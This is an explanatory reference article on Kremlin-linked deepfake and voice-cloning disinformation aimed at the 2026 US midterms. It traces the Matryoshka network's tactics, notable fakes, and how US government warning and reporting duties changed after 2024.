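# The Russian AI deepfake campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections

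## Background on Russian influence operations and the 2026 midterms

In the two months before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, fake videos made or altered with artificial intelligence spread on X, attacking the Democratic Party and its candidates for Congress. In the first videos, which surfaced in early September, Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and other celebrities appeared to urge Americans not to vote for Democrats. Antibot4Navalny, an anonymous volunteer group that tracks pro-Russian accounts (some reports call it Bot Blocker), linked the clips to Matryoshka, a network with ties to the Kremlin (Meduza, *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote*, 2026). On 18 September The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had concluded, in classified assessments, that the Kremlin had authorised a campaign (summarised in NV, *US intelligence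 detects new campaign ahead of November midterms*, 2026). On 20 October new videos falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual assault, and researchers attributed them to a different Russian operation, Storm-1516. A day later Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, told reporters that a classified report described Russian efforts against their party. By the last week of October a fake newscast about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, was also circulating, according to *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (MPR News, 2026). The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Talarico won in Texas (Mesa, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, 2026).

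### What the midterms decided

Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. In 2026 voters chose all 435 members of the House of Representatives and 35 of the 100 senators. Republicans held both chambers before the election. A House majority takes 218 seats, and the Democrats needed a net gain of four seats to win the Senate, according to Newsroom America's *Americans Vote in Midterms* (2026). Republicans had 53 senators and the Democrats had 47, counting two independents who sit with them, but Republicans needed only 50 to keep control because Vice President JD Vance breaks ties. A majority would give the Democrats the power to constrain President Donald Trump in the last two years of his term through legislation, federal spending and the committees that oversee his administration.

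Most Senate seats were not up for election, so control of the chamber depended on a few states, including North Carolina, Michigan, Maine, Ohio and Texas. The late fake videos about individual candidates targeted Ohio and Texas.

In October, the Democrats were well ahead on the "generic ballot", a poll question about which party's candidate people would back for the House. Reuters/Ipsos had them up 53% to 44% among likely voters, with a margin of error of 2.4 points (Political Wire, *Democrats Hold Big Lead on Generic Ballot*, 2026). A Verasight poll released on 21 October put them ahead by 54% to 42% among likely voters and by 52% to 41% among registered voters, the widest leads in 17 rounds of the survey since May 2025 (Morris, *Poll*, 2026). In the same month, ABC News reported that Trump's approval rating had hit a record low (*Democrats lead Republicans in House vote choice*, 2026).

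The Democrats had roughly the same lead half a year before the first fake celebrity appeared, which matters for any claim about how the videos affected the vote. Morris's previous high among registered voters was 10.1 points, in February, compared with 10.4 in October. On election day, the Democrats took seven Senate seats from the Republicans, giving them at least 54, and the Associated Press put their House total at about 255, as Mesa reported.

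### Why Moscow takes an interest

Russia's interest in the midterms is mainly about Ukraine. The United States has armed Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and Congress approves the funding. Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, said in NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) that Russia's main issue "is and has to be Ukraine".

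Landay (2026) reports in *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation* that, in the weeks before Warner and Himes spoke, Trump had eased economic sanctions on Russia and increased pressure on Ukraine to stop fighting. A Democratic Congress would be better placed to resist these policies, which gives the Kremlin a motive to prefer a Republican one, though this is an inference from the politics. The preference may not be strictly partisan, since Warner and Himes told reporters that Russia opposes candidates of either party who have backed Ukraine.

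Russian operators also want to deepen divisions among Americans and weaken their confidence in democracy, whoever wins, according to researchers and lawmakers cited by NPR. Lisa Kaplan, founder of the threat intelligence company Alethea, thinks of Russia as "essentially a dark money PAC", a political fund that hides its donors. Everyone knows it will run advertisements, in her view, and the useful question is whether they influence anyone. Linvill doubts that they change minds. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," he said, but an operation can reinforce what people already believe. Kaplan thinks the last posts before an election are meant less to shape views than to affect turnout by stirring anger or fear.

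### Influence, interference and the other terms

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to shape what people in another country think or do, for example by spreading false stories. The US intelligence report *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (National Intelligence Council, 2021) defines *election influence* as any overt or covert effort by a foreign government, or people acting for it, to affect a US election, including its candidates, parties, voters or political processes. A fake video of a film star falls under this definition. *Election interference* is the subset aimed at the technical side of voting (registration, casting and counting ballots, and reporting results), so it would include deleting names from a voter roll.

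Journalists and politicians often use "interference" or "meddling" for both influence campaigns and attacks on voting systems, which can make compatible findings seem to conflict. In January 2017 the US intelligence agencies published their conclusion that Russia had run an influence campaign to help Trump in the 2016 election. In July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, accused the Obama administration of having "manufactured" that intelligence. Connecticut Public's *Trump's spy chief claims the Obama administration 'manufactured' intel on Russia* (2025) describes how the timeline she released focused on officials' conclusions that Russia probably had not used, and would not use, cyber means to compromise voting systems or change tallies. One email from the period reported "no indication of a Russian threat to directly manipulate the actual vote count". That finding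 is about interference and does not contradict the 2017 conclusion about influence. The 2017 document itself describes Russian access to state and local electoral boards but includes the judgement that the systems involved played no part in counting votes. Himes made the same distinction in October 2026, when he said that nothing pointed to interference but that there was "a pretty robust influence environment".

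A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. It can include real material. *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators behind the first celebrity clips took real footage, manipulated the sound and added CNN's logo. Voice cloning uses AI to produce new speech in a real person's voice from recordings of it, so a forger can leave the picture largely unchanged. Some fake videos are not deepfakes. In 2024, a widely reported clip showed a woman claiming that Kamala Harris, the Democratic presidential candidate, had injured her in a hit-and-run. A US intelligence official blamed "Russian influence actors" but said they had staged the video rather than generated it with AI, according to a wire report carried by MyJoyOnline.

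A bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software, and it often poses as a person. A few dozen bots can make a post look popular before any real user has seen it.

Attribution is a judgement about who is behind an operation, whether a network, a company, an intelligence service or a government, and the confidence can differ for each. *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, explains how analysts attribute cyber operations. An attribution "usually is not a simple statement of who conducted an operation" but a series of judgements about whether the incident was isolated, who the likely perpetrator was, what the motive might have been, and whether a foreign government ordered or led it. Analysts state how likely something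 is separately from their confidence in that judgement, which is low, moderate or high depending on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. They can therefore be quite sure that one network posted a set of videos and much less sure who in Moscow, if anyone, approved them.

### What US agencies found, 2016 to 2024

The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) concluded with high confidence that President Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign aimed at the 2016 US election to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Hillary Clinton, and that he and his government had a clear preference for Donald Trump. Russian military intelligence, the GRU, took emails from the Democratic Party and passed them to WikiLeaks. The CIA and the FBI also had high confidence that Moscow had tried to help Trump's chances of winning, while the NSA had moderate confidence. In July 2025,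 the CIA released a memo that faulted the work behind the 2016 finding. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that analysts wrote the memo on the orders of CIA director John Ratcliffe, a Trump loyalist who had criticized the Russia investigation while in Congress.

The public record on the 2018 midterms is thinner. Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, sent a report to the president that December and summarised it in a short public statement. He said Russia, China and Iran had all conducted "influence activities and messaging campaigns" aimed at the United States, as quoted in RFE/RL's *U.S. Intelligence Chief Says Russia, Iran Sought To Influence 2018 Midterm Voters*. He also said the intelligence agencies had no reports of any compromise of election infrastructure that would have stopped people voting or changed the count. He did not say which party, if any, Russia favoured.

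In 2020 Russia again supported Trump. The National Intelligence Council judged, with high confidence, that Putin had authorised operations to denigrate Joe Biden and the Democratic Party, support Trump, undermine confidence in the vote and widen social divisions. Russia mainly fed allegations about Biden and Ukraine to American media and officials through people linked to Russian intelligence. Russian accounts also sometimes tried to discourage left-leaning Americans from voting by suggesting that neither candidate was worth it, an earlier version of the 2026 celebrity message. US intelligence agencies had no indication that any foreign actor had tried to alter the voting process.

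The 2022 midterms are the closest precedent for 2026. The agencies assessed with high confidence that Russia sought to denigrate the Democratic Party and undermine confidence in the election, "most likely to undermine US support for Ukraine", as quoted in ABC 17 News' *China, Russia, Iran and Cuba all tried to meddle*. The Kremlin had studied American audiences in some detail and identified groups it thought receptive to talk of "traditional values". However, no foreign leader ordered a campaign on the scale of 2016, according to CBS News' *China showed "greater willingness" to influence U.S. midterm elections in 2022*.

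The judgements on 2024 date from before the vote. Officials warned for months that Russia was trying to undermine the Democratic nominee and erode support for Ukraine, Michigan Public (2024) reported. In September 2024, an ODNI official told reporters that Russia had produced more AI content about the election than any other country, to boost Trump and denigrate Harris. That month the Justice Department indicted two employees of Russian state media and the Treasury sanctioned ten people and two entities over the influence efforts, according to DFRLab's *US catches Russia red-handed attempting to manipulate 2024 presidential election* (2024). ODNI's *Foreign Threats to US Elections After Voting Ends in 2024* (2024) expected foreign governments to refrain from attacking vote counts, which they almost certainly could not change enough to matter without being detected. It considered lies about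 the counting more likely. Before the election, Storm-1516 released a fake video of someone tearing up ballots for Trump, which counts as influence rather than interference because no real ballots were touched.

Warner said in October 2026 that Russia had spread disinformation to undermine Democrats in "every election cycle since 2016" (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). Public findings support his claim for 2016, 2020, 2022 and 2024. For 2018, they show that Russia was active but not which party it favored, although Warner has access to classified material that might.

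In both the 2016 and the 2020 assessments, the agencies stated that they had not judged the operations' effect on the outcome, because their job is to monitor foreign actors, not to analyse American public opinion. Their findings that Moscow wanted one side to win therefore do not show whether it changed any votes.

Russia denies interfering in US elections, both in 2016 and since. In September 2016, Putin rejected any "state-level" Russian role in the leak of the Democratic Party's data and called the search for its source a distraction.

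### The three operations

Researchers track Russian influence work as separate operations, often using several names for the same one. Three are relevant to the midterms. Doppelgänger, run by a sanctioned Russian firm called the Social Design Agency, is known for cloning news websites and posting in bulk. Storm-1516 stages fake video testimony, often using actors whose faces it swaps with AI, and spreads it through influencers. Researchers link it to Russian military intelligence. Matryoshka, also called Operation Overload and Storm-1679, is the Kremlin-linked network behind the celebrity videos. It was passing off its clips as the work of real news outlets well before it turned to the midterms.

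## How the Matryoshka network worked before the midterms

On 5 September 2023 an account on X shared a fake Fox News report and asked several media organisations to verify it. *Matriochka* (2024), a technical report by VIGINUM, the French government service that tracks foreign manipulation of online debate, treats this as the network's first apparent operation. By June 2024 VIGINUM had counted at least 90 operations.

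Antibot4Navalny named the network and exposed it with the news agency AFP in January 2024. The name refers to Russian nesting dolls because some accounts shared a post containing a fake report and other accounts then shared that post, according to The New Arab's *Pro-Russian disinfo campaign targets TNA sister publication*. CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, and Reset Tech, a London nonprofit, had been following the same material on Telegram. When they learned that fact-checkers were also receiving emails about it, they renamed the campaign Operation Overload to cover all of this activity.

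*Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024), their first study, drew on more than 250 fakes from August 2023 to April 2024, 100 accounts on X, and 221 emails sent to 20 organisations. The network certainly sent more emails than that, because the researchers saw only those that recipients had kept and passed on. The study and VIGINUM's report agree on most points, but they are not fully independent, because a VIGINUM team leader was one of the study's two outside reviewers.

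### Making and spreading a fake

The operators start by impersonating a real organisation. Atanasova and colleagues analysed more than 150 videos and found that over 85% carried the logo of a Western news outlet, most often a French or German one. The makers cut together stock clips and old YouTube footage, added subtitles and royalty-free music, and kept the videos under two minutes. One video with the logo of the German broadcaster BR24 claimed that a Ukrainian refugee had stolen tropical fish from the Berlin Aquarium, eaten them and ended up in hospital. The photograph of the supposed thief came from a Russian dating site.

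Ninety-two of the videos were about Ukraine. The videos mentioned American politics when it affected the war. In April 2024, within days of the House of Representatives approving military aid, a fake New York Times video claimed Hamas had warned that weapons sent to Ukraine would reach terrorists.

Little of this early work needed AI. The researchers also collected 53 pictures of political graffiti on walls in European cities, and 42 of them showed signs of forgery. Hannes Mareen, an image forensics specialist at Ghent University, thought a designer had probably drawn the graffiti in ordinary software and blended it into photographs of real streets, because AI image generators struggled with text and consistent perspective. The operators reused these pictures heavily. For example, they might put a forged photograph of graffiti inside a forged screenshot of a Le Parisien article about the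 same graffiti. Atanasova and colleagues call this layering "content amalgamation".

The fakes usually appeared first on Russian-language Telegram channels. In three cases that VIGINUM timed, the post on X followed roughly two to five days later. This route was one reason VIGINUM suspected a foreign actor. It also suspected that third parties had made the material and perhaps paid the channels to post it, but it had no technical evidence linking them to the operation on X.

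On X, two or three accounts, which researchers call seeders, posted the fake within minutes of each other. After 30 to 45 minutes, a second group began replying to news organisations with the seeders' post and a request to check it. These replies went out about every 45 seconds for several hours, and in later operations the accounts swapped roles. In February 2024 one account posted a fake film poster about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and a partner account then sent 128 replies aimed at more than 140 organisations. VIGINUM thinks people probably did this by hand, because they made mistakes that software would be unlikely to make. One pasted a message meant for a different account, and another tagged the wrong journalist.

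Many of the accounts had previous owners. AFP's early analysis, carried by the Kyiv Post, found that most appeared to have been dormant before they were hijacked. At least 20 of the 100 accounts that Atanasova and colleagues mapped were older accounts that had been repurposed, including one that had a photograph of a Puerto Rican teenager and had been silent for nine years. VIGINUM believes the operators bought most of their accounts up to February 2024 from a specialised dealer, because some had displayed the name of one such company, WebMasterMarket, a few weeks before joining the campaign. Both explanations can be true if dealers were selling stolen profiles.

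The network also uses bots to make its posts look popular. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, reviewed a sample of posts from early 2025 and reported in *Stolen voices* (2025) that all the engagement on them arrived within a single minute, shortly after they went online.

The emails came on weekdays, nearly all from Gmail addresses, with subject lines such as "Please check". The senders posed as concerned citizens and mostly linked to Telegram. On X, the replies reached the accounts of more than 800 organisations in over 75 countries, and nearly 70% of the accounts belonged to journalists, news outlets or fact-checkers. The total includes some accounts that were tagged only because a reply on X also tags everyone mentioned in the original post. VIGINUM counted fewer accounts, just over 500.

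### Why alert the people who debunk fakes?

Atanasova and colleagues argue that the operators benefit from sending fakes to fact-checkers even when the fakes are exposed. Checking a fake takes time away from more important work, and a published debunk spreads the story to readers who would never open a Russian Telegram channel. For about 50 of the fakes, the researchers found 250 articles by fact-checkers and news organisations. In one case they charted, posting peaked when the debunks came out and then stopped. The fake resurfaced occasionally weeks later, possibly to prompt more checks.

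In February 2024 a journalist at CORRECTIV, a German investigative outlet, replied to one of the senders with feedback on the stories. The sender answered politely and asked whether CORRECTIV's work could be "seen by as many people as possible". The exchange does not prove that the operators want coverage even if it is a debunk, although Atanasova and colleagues treat it as proof. The sender was still posing as a concerned citizen, and a real one might have asked the same thing. The 250 articles are better evidence, at least that the tactic produced coverage.

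VIGINUM instead thinks the campaign's main aim is probably to discredit Western media and fact-checkers, in public if they respond, and that winning an audience comes second. It cites the tiny view counts as evidence. The operators sent one fake graffiti image to 162 accounts on X, and eight days later it had 720 views. But such a low figure also supports the other explanation, since even a modest fact-check would have multiplied the image's audience.

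ISD adds that coverage may make the operation seem more influential than it is, which would presumably help the people running it justify its budget. In *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), ISD recommended writing about the network only when a post catches on with real users, the tactics change, or a large dataset reveals something useful. CheckFirst's milder advice is that journalists who cover a single fake should always describe the campaign behind it.

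### More fakes and cloned voices

Output rose sharply from late 2024. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, which summarises the company's third report with Reset Tech, lists over 700 emails and nearly 600 unique fakes since September 2024. The fakes used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions and circulated on Telegram, X, Bluesky and eventually TikTok.

*A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, Reader Supported News' reprint of a WIRED article on the report, gives the exact number of fakes as 587 in eight months, compared with 230 in the year from July 2023 to June 2024. The monthly rate rose nearly fourfold, from about 19 to about 73. Measured against the first study's count of more than 250 fakes by April 2024, the increase is closer to two and a half times. The email totals are harder to compare because they depend on how many recipients came forward.

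The researchers attribute the growth to free consumer AI tools available online. Operators made most of the 587 pieces with the help of AI and could quickly produce several versions of one story in several languages.

The network came to use voice cloning routinely. ISD examined 135 pieces of content that the network posted on X between January and March 2025, in ten languages and with the logos or voices of 81 organisations. About 40% of the videos combined what looked like real footage of an academic, journalist or police officer with AI-generated audio. The speaker would begin as themselves and then appear to say something false or inflammatory. The operators cloned the voices of academics roughly four times as often as those of people from other fields, probably because viewers trust professors but do not know their voices. Viewers are more likely to know the voices of celebrities, whom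 the network impersonated in September 2026.

### The fake E! News report about Ben Stiller and USAID

The network's best-known success before the midterms was a fake video about the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which distributed American foreign aid. The video also involved Hollywood, though no star spoke in it. It was shared by Elon Musk, who owns X and was then running the government's cost-cutting office. In early 2025 the Trump administration was dismantling USAID, and Musk had called it a criminal organisation. According to The Insider's *Fake video about USAID shutdown shared by Elon Musk*, several fake videos about the agency began circulating on X and Bluesky on 3 February with the branding of Voice of America, France 24 and the entertainment outlet E! News.

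The fake E! News video described by Travis (2025) in *Fact Check* lasted 36 seconds and showed graphics with the outlet's logo and watermark while a woman with a British accent read a script. She said that USAID had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine after the Russian invasion, and listed the sums: $20 million for Angelina Jolie, $8 million for Orlando Bloom, $5 million for Sean Penn, $4 million for Ben Stiller and $1.5 million for Jean-Claude Van Damme. The payments were supposedly meant to make Zelensky more popular abroad, especially in the United States.

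The visits were real and only the payments were invented, which made the story easier to believe. Stiller had met Zelensky in June 2022 as an ambassador for the UN refugee agency, and Penn had travelled to Ukraine repeatedly to film a documentary. Atanasova and colleagues had already described this habit of tying a falsehood to real events. In this case, the operators also picked an agency that Musk was attacking that week.

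The false claim that USAID paid celebrities to visit Ukraine ran in Russian before it spread widely in English. Atkinson (2025), in *False claims USAID paid celebs to visit Ukraine linked to Russian disinformation*, found it on Russian Telegram channels and on two pro-Kremlin outlets, Tsargrad and Pravda. Pravda is a network of websites that recycle Russian state media, and its article named Tsargrad as the source, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025). StopFake documented that the Russian news site gazeta.ru also published the supposed fees, so the fake served a Russian audience as well.

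On 5 February a popular conservative account on X posted the video, telling Americans that USAID had spent their taxes on celebrity trips. Musk shared it, followed by Donald Trump Jr., who wrote that USAID might be "the biggest fraud ever committed against the American people". Meduza's *Elon Musk and Trump Jr. repost fake E! News video about USAID* (2025) reported that the post had 3.8 million views a day later, and ISD later counted 4.2 million. The Insider reported more than 13 million views for the video, plus 12 million for a thread summarising it. The lower figures cover a single post, while The Insider does not say how it reached its total. None of these figures shows how many different people watched the video.

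Stiller denied the claims on X the same day, writing that he had "completely self-funded" his trip and calling them "lies coming from Russian media". According to Check Your Fact's *FACT CHECK* (2025), Olga Robinson of BBC Verify pointed out that the video was not on the E! News site and closely resembled a Russian operation her team had investigated. E! News disowned the clip on 6 February. The UN refugee agency confirmed that Stiller pays for his own travel, and *No, USAID didn’t pay Hollywood actors millions of dollars to visit Ukraine* (Ahmed, 2025) quotes Penn's lawyer as saying that Penn had also paid for his own. Atkinson found no evidence of the payments in the official database of federal spending.

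Antibot4Navalny attributed the video to Matryoshka. Linvill, the Clemson researcher, said the video had "every indication" of being a Russian fabrication and traced it to an X account that often shares content from Russian disinformation campaigns.

The video spread because a large American account shared it and more prominent people followed, not because of the journalists whom the network tags and emails. ISD found that no other post in its sample of 135 reached many real users. The operators may be content with that rate. "If one out of 100 videos gets traction, that's a win", said Joseph Bodnar, a senior manager at ISD.

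### European elections and the Epstein files

While the USAID video was spreading, the network directed most of its effort at Europe. Germany, which voted on 23 February 2025, was the most frequent target in ISD's sample. The network posted fake warnings of terrorist attacks on polling stations, attributing them to German, American, British and Israeli intelligence agencies. One post said that voting was "not worth dying for" unless the vote went to the far-right Alternative für Deutschland. The network was trying to keep people at home, as it would with the celebrity videos in 2026, but here it relied on fear.

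On Bluesky the network impersonated real people. *Operation Overload* (Fecher, Warren and colleagues, 2026), a study from Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, tracked these accounts in January and February 2025 with help from Antibot4Navalny. The operators chose moderately well-known people, from political candidates to university staff, who used X but had not yet joined Bluesky. Other users had no genuine profile to compare, so they had little reason to suspect the copy. The accounts promoted right-wing German politics before the country's election.

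In the second quarter of 2025 the network turned to Moldova, which had a parliamentary election in September. More than a quarter of the posts ISD collected on X were about the country, and many accused its pro-Western president, Maia Sandu, of corruption. The operators had also simplified their work, with 96% of posts in English, up from 69%, and only 7% impersonating individuals. ISD saw little effort to influence the elections in Poland and Romania that spring, but CheckFirst lists Poland among the campaign's recent targets. This may be because CheckFirst monitored Telegram and ISD did not.

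The platforms were now removing more of the material. X had taken down 73% of the posts in ISD's sample, compared with 20% the quarter before, and Bluesky and TikTok had removed more than 90%.

In February 2026, after the US Justice Department released new documents about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, the network used them against Western politicians and Ukraine. Antibot4Navalny found posts imitating major Western outlets, including a fake video claiming that Zelensky knew Ukrainian children were being supplied to Epstein. Seldon's *Report Highlights AI-Driven Russian Bot Network Using Scandals for Influence Operations* describes a campaign of fabricated media and many fake accounts posting in coordination across several platforms.

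The analytics firm EdgeTheory found that the operators mixed invented names from the Epstein case with real facts, which made the inventions more credible. They also cloned the voices of well-known journalists for fake podcasts, and sometimes produced videos of supposed witnesses within hours of a real news report. According to the Odessa Journal, EdgeTheory took this speed as a sign of powerful computing infrastructure and direct state funding. Speed alone does not show either, because the network had already produced a large amount of material with free tools a year earlier.

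By the summer of 2026, the network was also targeting regional politicians. German authorities identified Matryoshka activity before state elections in Saxony-Anhalt, Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania and Berlin. According to Nazari and Smirnova's *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*, the broadcaster ZDF reported on fabricated allegations against little-known state politicians.

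The network next targeted Sweden, publishing at least six videos on 18 August, less than a month before the country's national election. The videos attacked two governing parties, the Moderates and the Christian Democrats, along with Ukraine, Ukrainian refugees and Germany. They carried the branding of the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter and five foreign outlets, including AFP and Der Spiegel, perhaps to suggest that media across Europe were reporting the same thing. Two days later, a fake Euronews report claimed that Russian election interference was a myth spread by ruling parties in Sweden, Germany and France.

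The method had barely changed since 2023. A seeder account posted each video and tagged news organisations, other accounts reposted it, and someone sent the links to TjekDet, a Danish fact-checking organisation. Individual posts showed between 133,000 and 211,000 views, but Nazari and Smirnova think fake accounts generated many of these views and few real users engaged. They warned Swedish civil society groups not to waste time checking the videos one by one. They noted that nobody had yet identified the people who run Matryoshka.

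Nazari and Smirnova's organisations reported the videos to X on 22 August as illegal impersonation. X rejected the reports the next day, then removed the videos on 24 August. By then the network was already posting about France's 2027 presidential election. The first fake American celebrities appeared in early September.

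## How US government warnings about foreign influence changed after 2024

Two years before the fake celebrity videos, US officials publicly blamed Russia for a fake election video about a day after it appeared. The 20-second clip began circulating on X on 31 October 2024, five days before the presidential election. In it, a man who described himself as a Haitian immigrant said he would vote several times for Kamala Harris in two Georgia counties, and showed several Georgia identity cards with different names and addresses. That night Brad Raffensperger, who oversaw the state's elections, called the video "obviously fake" and probably the work of Russian trolls, according to ABC News (2024). The Associated Press found that the details on two of the cards matched no registered voter in either county.

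On Friday ODNI, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect voting systems, issued a joint statement (ODNI, 2024) assessing that "Russian influence actors" had made the video. They based this on information available to the intelligence agencies and on the earlier activities of other Russian influence actors, including videos. They named no organisation or individual and gave no level of confidence, so readers could not check the judgement. Darren Linvill of Clemson was more specific, saying that the video's style and the way it spread resembled the work of Storm-1516. The agencies also blamed Russia, without citing evidence, for a second video that accused someone associated with the Democratic ticket of taking a bribe from an entertainer.

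The original Georgia post was gone by Friday morning, but copies were still spreading widely. The agencies were trying to expose the fake before it could circulate unchecked for days. They had tried to do the same a week earlier with a video of someone tearing up ballots in Pennsylvania. ODNI (2024) and its partners relied on almost the same grounds in their 25 October statement on the Pennsylvania video. The Washington Times (2024) pointed out that the agencies did not say where that video had been shared or which Russians were responsible.

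Officials gave slightly more detail about a false accusation of illegal activity against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president. In a 21 October update, ODNI (2024) reported that analysts had examined electronic media connected with the claim and found "several indicators of manipulation" that fitted Russian tactics from the same campaign. It did not list the indicators.

These statements followed regular public briefings. At the 23 September 2024 briefing, an ODNI official said that Russian actors had altered videos of Harris's speeches to make her look bad, personally and in comparison with Trump. Michigan Public reported that they might have used AI or ordinary editing tools. The official called AI an "accelerant" for influence operations but "not yet a revolutionary influence tool", because foreign operators still had to get around the restrictions in commercial AI tools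 without being caught, develop sophisticated models of their own, and target and distribute the results well. The first two obstacles mattered less than the official implied, given how much Matryoshka produced over the following months with free consumer tools, though the network still found distribution difficult.

### The rules for warning voters and targets

Officials decide whether to issue such warnings under a procedure called the notification framework, which ODNI's *Overview of the Process for the Executive Branch to Notify the Public* describes. When an agency obtains relevant intelligence, ODNI convenes specialists from several agencies to judge whether it is credible. "When appropriate", ODNI passes their assessment to a group of senior officials from those agencies and from the Defense, Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security departments, who consider whether to warn anyone.

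If the recommendation is for a private warning, the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security delivers it. The recipient might be a candidate whom a foreign government is targeting, according to the Foreign Malign Influence Center's *FMI Primer* (2024). If the recommendation is for a public warning, the Director of National Intelligence convenes a group of cabinet secretaries and agency heads, including the attorney general and the directors of the CIA, FBI, NSA and CISA. The group decides whether to warn the public, what kind of warning to give and which agency should give it. Separate policies cover warnings to victims of crimes such as hacking, and to election officials whose systems face a cyber threat.

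Officials have to consider whether a warning would expose intelligence sources, how specific the information is, and whether publicity would make the operation less effective. They may not consider party politics or use a warning to censor or chill political speech. Researchers disagree about whether publicity weakens Matryoshka, whose operators appear to want their fakes debunked. The question was easier to answer for the Georgia video, which already had a large audience.

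In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported that career officials, not political appointees, chose which cases to put forward. The process took a week on average but could take as little as 24 hours, roughly how long the Georgia attribution took. However, the rules never require the government to warn voters. The president's appointees make the final decision on a public warning, and they meet to make it only if the Director of National Intelligence convenes them.

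### Executive Order 13848 and the duty to report

The government has firmer obligations after an election. *Executive Order 13848*, which Trump signed in September 2018, gives the Director of National Intelligence 45 days after any federal election to assess whether a foreign government tried to interfere. The assessment must identify, as far as possible, the methods, the people involved and the government that authorised or supported them. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security then have another 45 days to report whether any interference materially affected election infrastructure or the systems of parties and campaigns. The Treasury must impose "all appropriate sanctions". The order does not require anyone to assess whether the interference changed voters' minds.

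The order's definition of "foreign interference" is broader than the one intelligence analysts use. It covers any covert or deceptive act by a foreign government meant to influence an election or undermine confidence in it, including fake videos that don't involve voting systems.

The order is still in force. It rests on a national emergency that the president must renew every year. On 31 August 2026, days before the first celebrity videos surfaced, Trump extended the emergency for another year beyond 12 September. In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Foreign Interference* (2026), he named "the covert distribution of propaganda and disinformation" as part of the continuing threat.

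A 2019 law, now in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, separately requires the director to produce an assessment within 45 days of a federal election, so one would have been due by 18 December 2026 even if Trump had let the emergency lapse. Unlike the order, the law also requires the director to send the findings to Congress and to publish as much of them as the protection of sources allows within 60 days of the election, which means by 2 January 2027. Congress kept this requirement when it cut some of the intelligence agencies' reporting duties in December 2025, in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

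Another section of *Title 50* also requires the director to send congressional leaders and the relevant committees a report on foreign intelligence threats 180 days before an election and an update 90 days before it. For the midterms, these were due by 7 May and 5 August 2026. A further provision covers deepfakes and other manipulated media. The director must notify the two intelligence committees after determining that there is credible intelligence of a foreign attempt to use such media against US elections and that the attempt can be attributed. Neither provision requires the director to tell the public.

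### What the government cut

The new administration first closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Pam Bondi disbanded it on 5 February 2025, in one of her first acts as attorney general, CyberScoop (2025) reported. The first Trump administration had set it up to counter influence campaigns by Russia and other countries, according to Fortune (2025). The task force investigated operations and shared its findings with state and local officials and social media companies. In the memo disbanding it, which FARA.us quotes, Bondi also told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the laws on foreign agents only for conduct resembling traditional espionage.

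CISA lost about 1,000 employees, more than a third of its workforce, and reduced its election security training and technical help for state and local officials, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*. More than a dozen of those who left had reportedly monitored foreign disinformation about elections. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which coordinated responses to Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda, had already closed in December 2024 because Congress did not renew its authority. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its smaller successor in April 2025.

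On 20 August 2025, Gabbard announced a reorganisation that would leave ODNI with about 1,300 staff, down from nearly 2,000 when she took over in February and about 1,500 by mid-August, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). Gabbard described the reduction as more than 40%, and her office's fact sheet put it at nearly 50%. Defense One (2025) put it at about 35%, which matches the fall from nearly 2,000 to about 1,300.

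The reorganisation scaled back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Congress had created in 2022, and moved its work to other parts of ODNI. The center had drawn on all the intelligence agencies to produce warnings and assessments for policymakers and Congress. A second unit built relationships with other agencies, civil society and private companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community's Foreign Malign Influence Center* (2024). ODNI says it "refocused" the center on its *Transparency* page, which lists the administration's achievements. The December 2025 law ended two other ODNI offices but has no section on the center, so it neither ratified nor reversed Gabbard's decision. The law also ordered new hacking tests for voting systems, which help against interference but not influence.

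In March 2026, the intelligence agencies' annual public threat assessment omitted foreign threats to elections for the first time in nearly a decade, according to Defense One's *DNI's threat assessment omits foreign election interference* (2026).

### The argument over the cuts

ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation gives the administration's fullest case for scaling back the center. Gabbard's office argued that the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, both parts of ODNI, already monitored foreign influence, making a separate center redundant. It also accused the center and its predecessors of helping the previous administration suppress free speech and censor opponents. Bondi similarly said she was closing the FBI task force to free resources for "more pressing priorities" and end the risk of further "weaponization".

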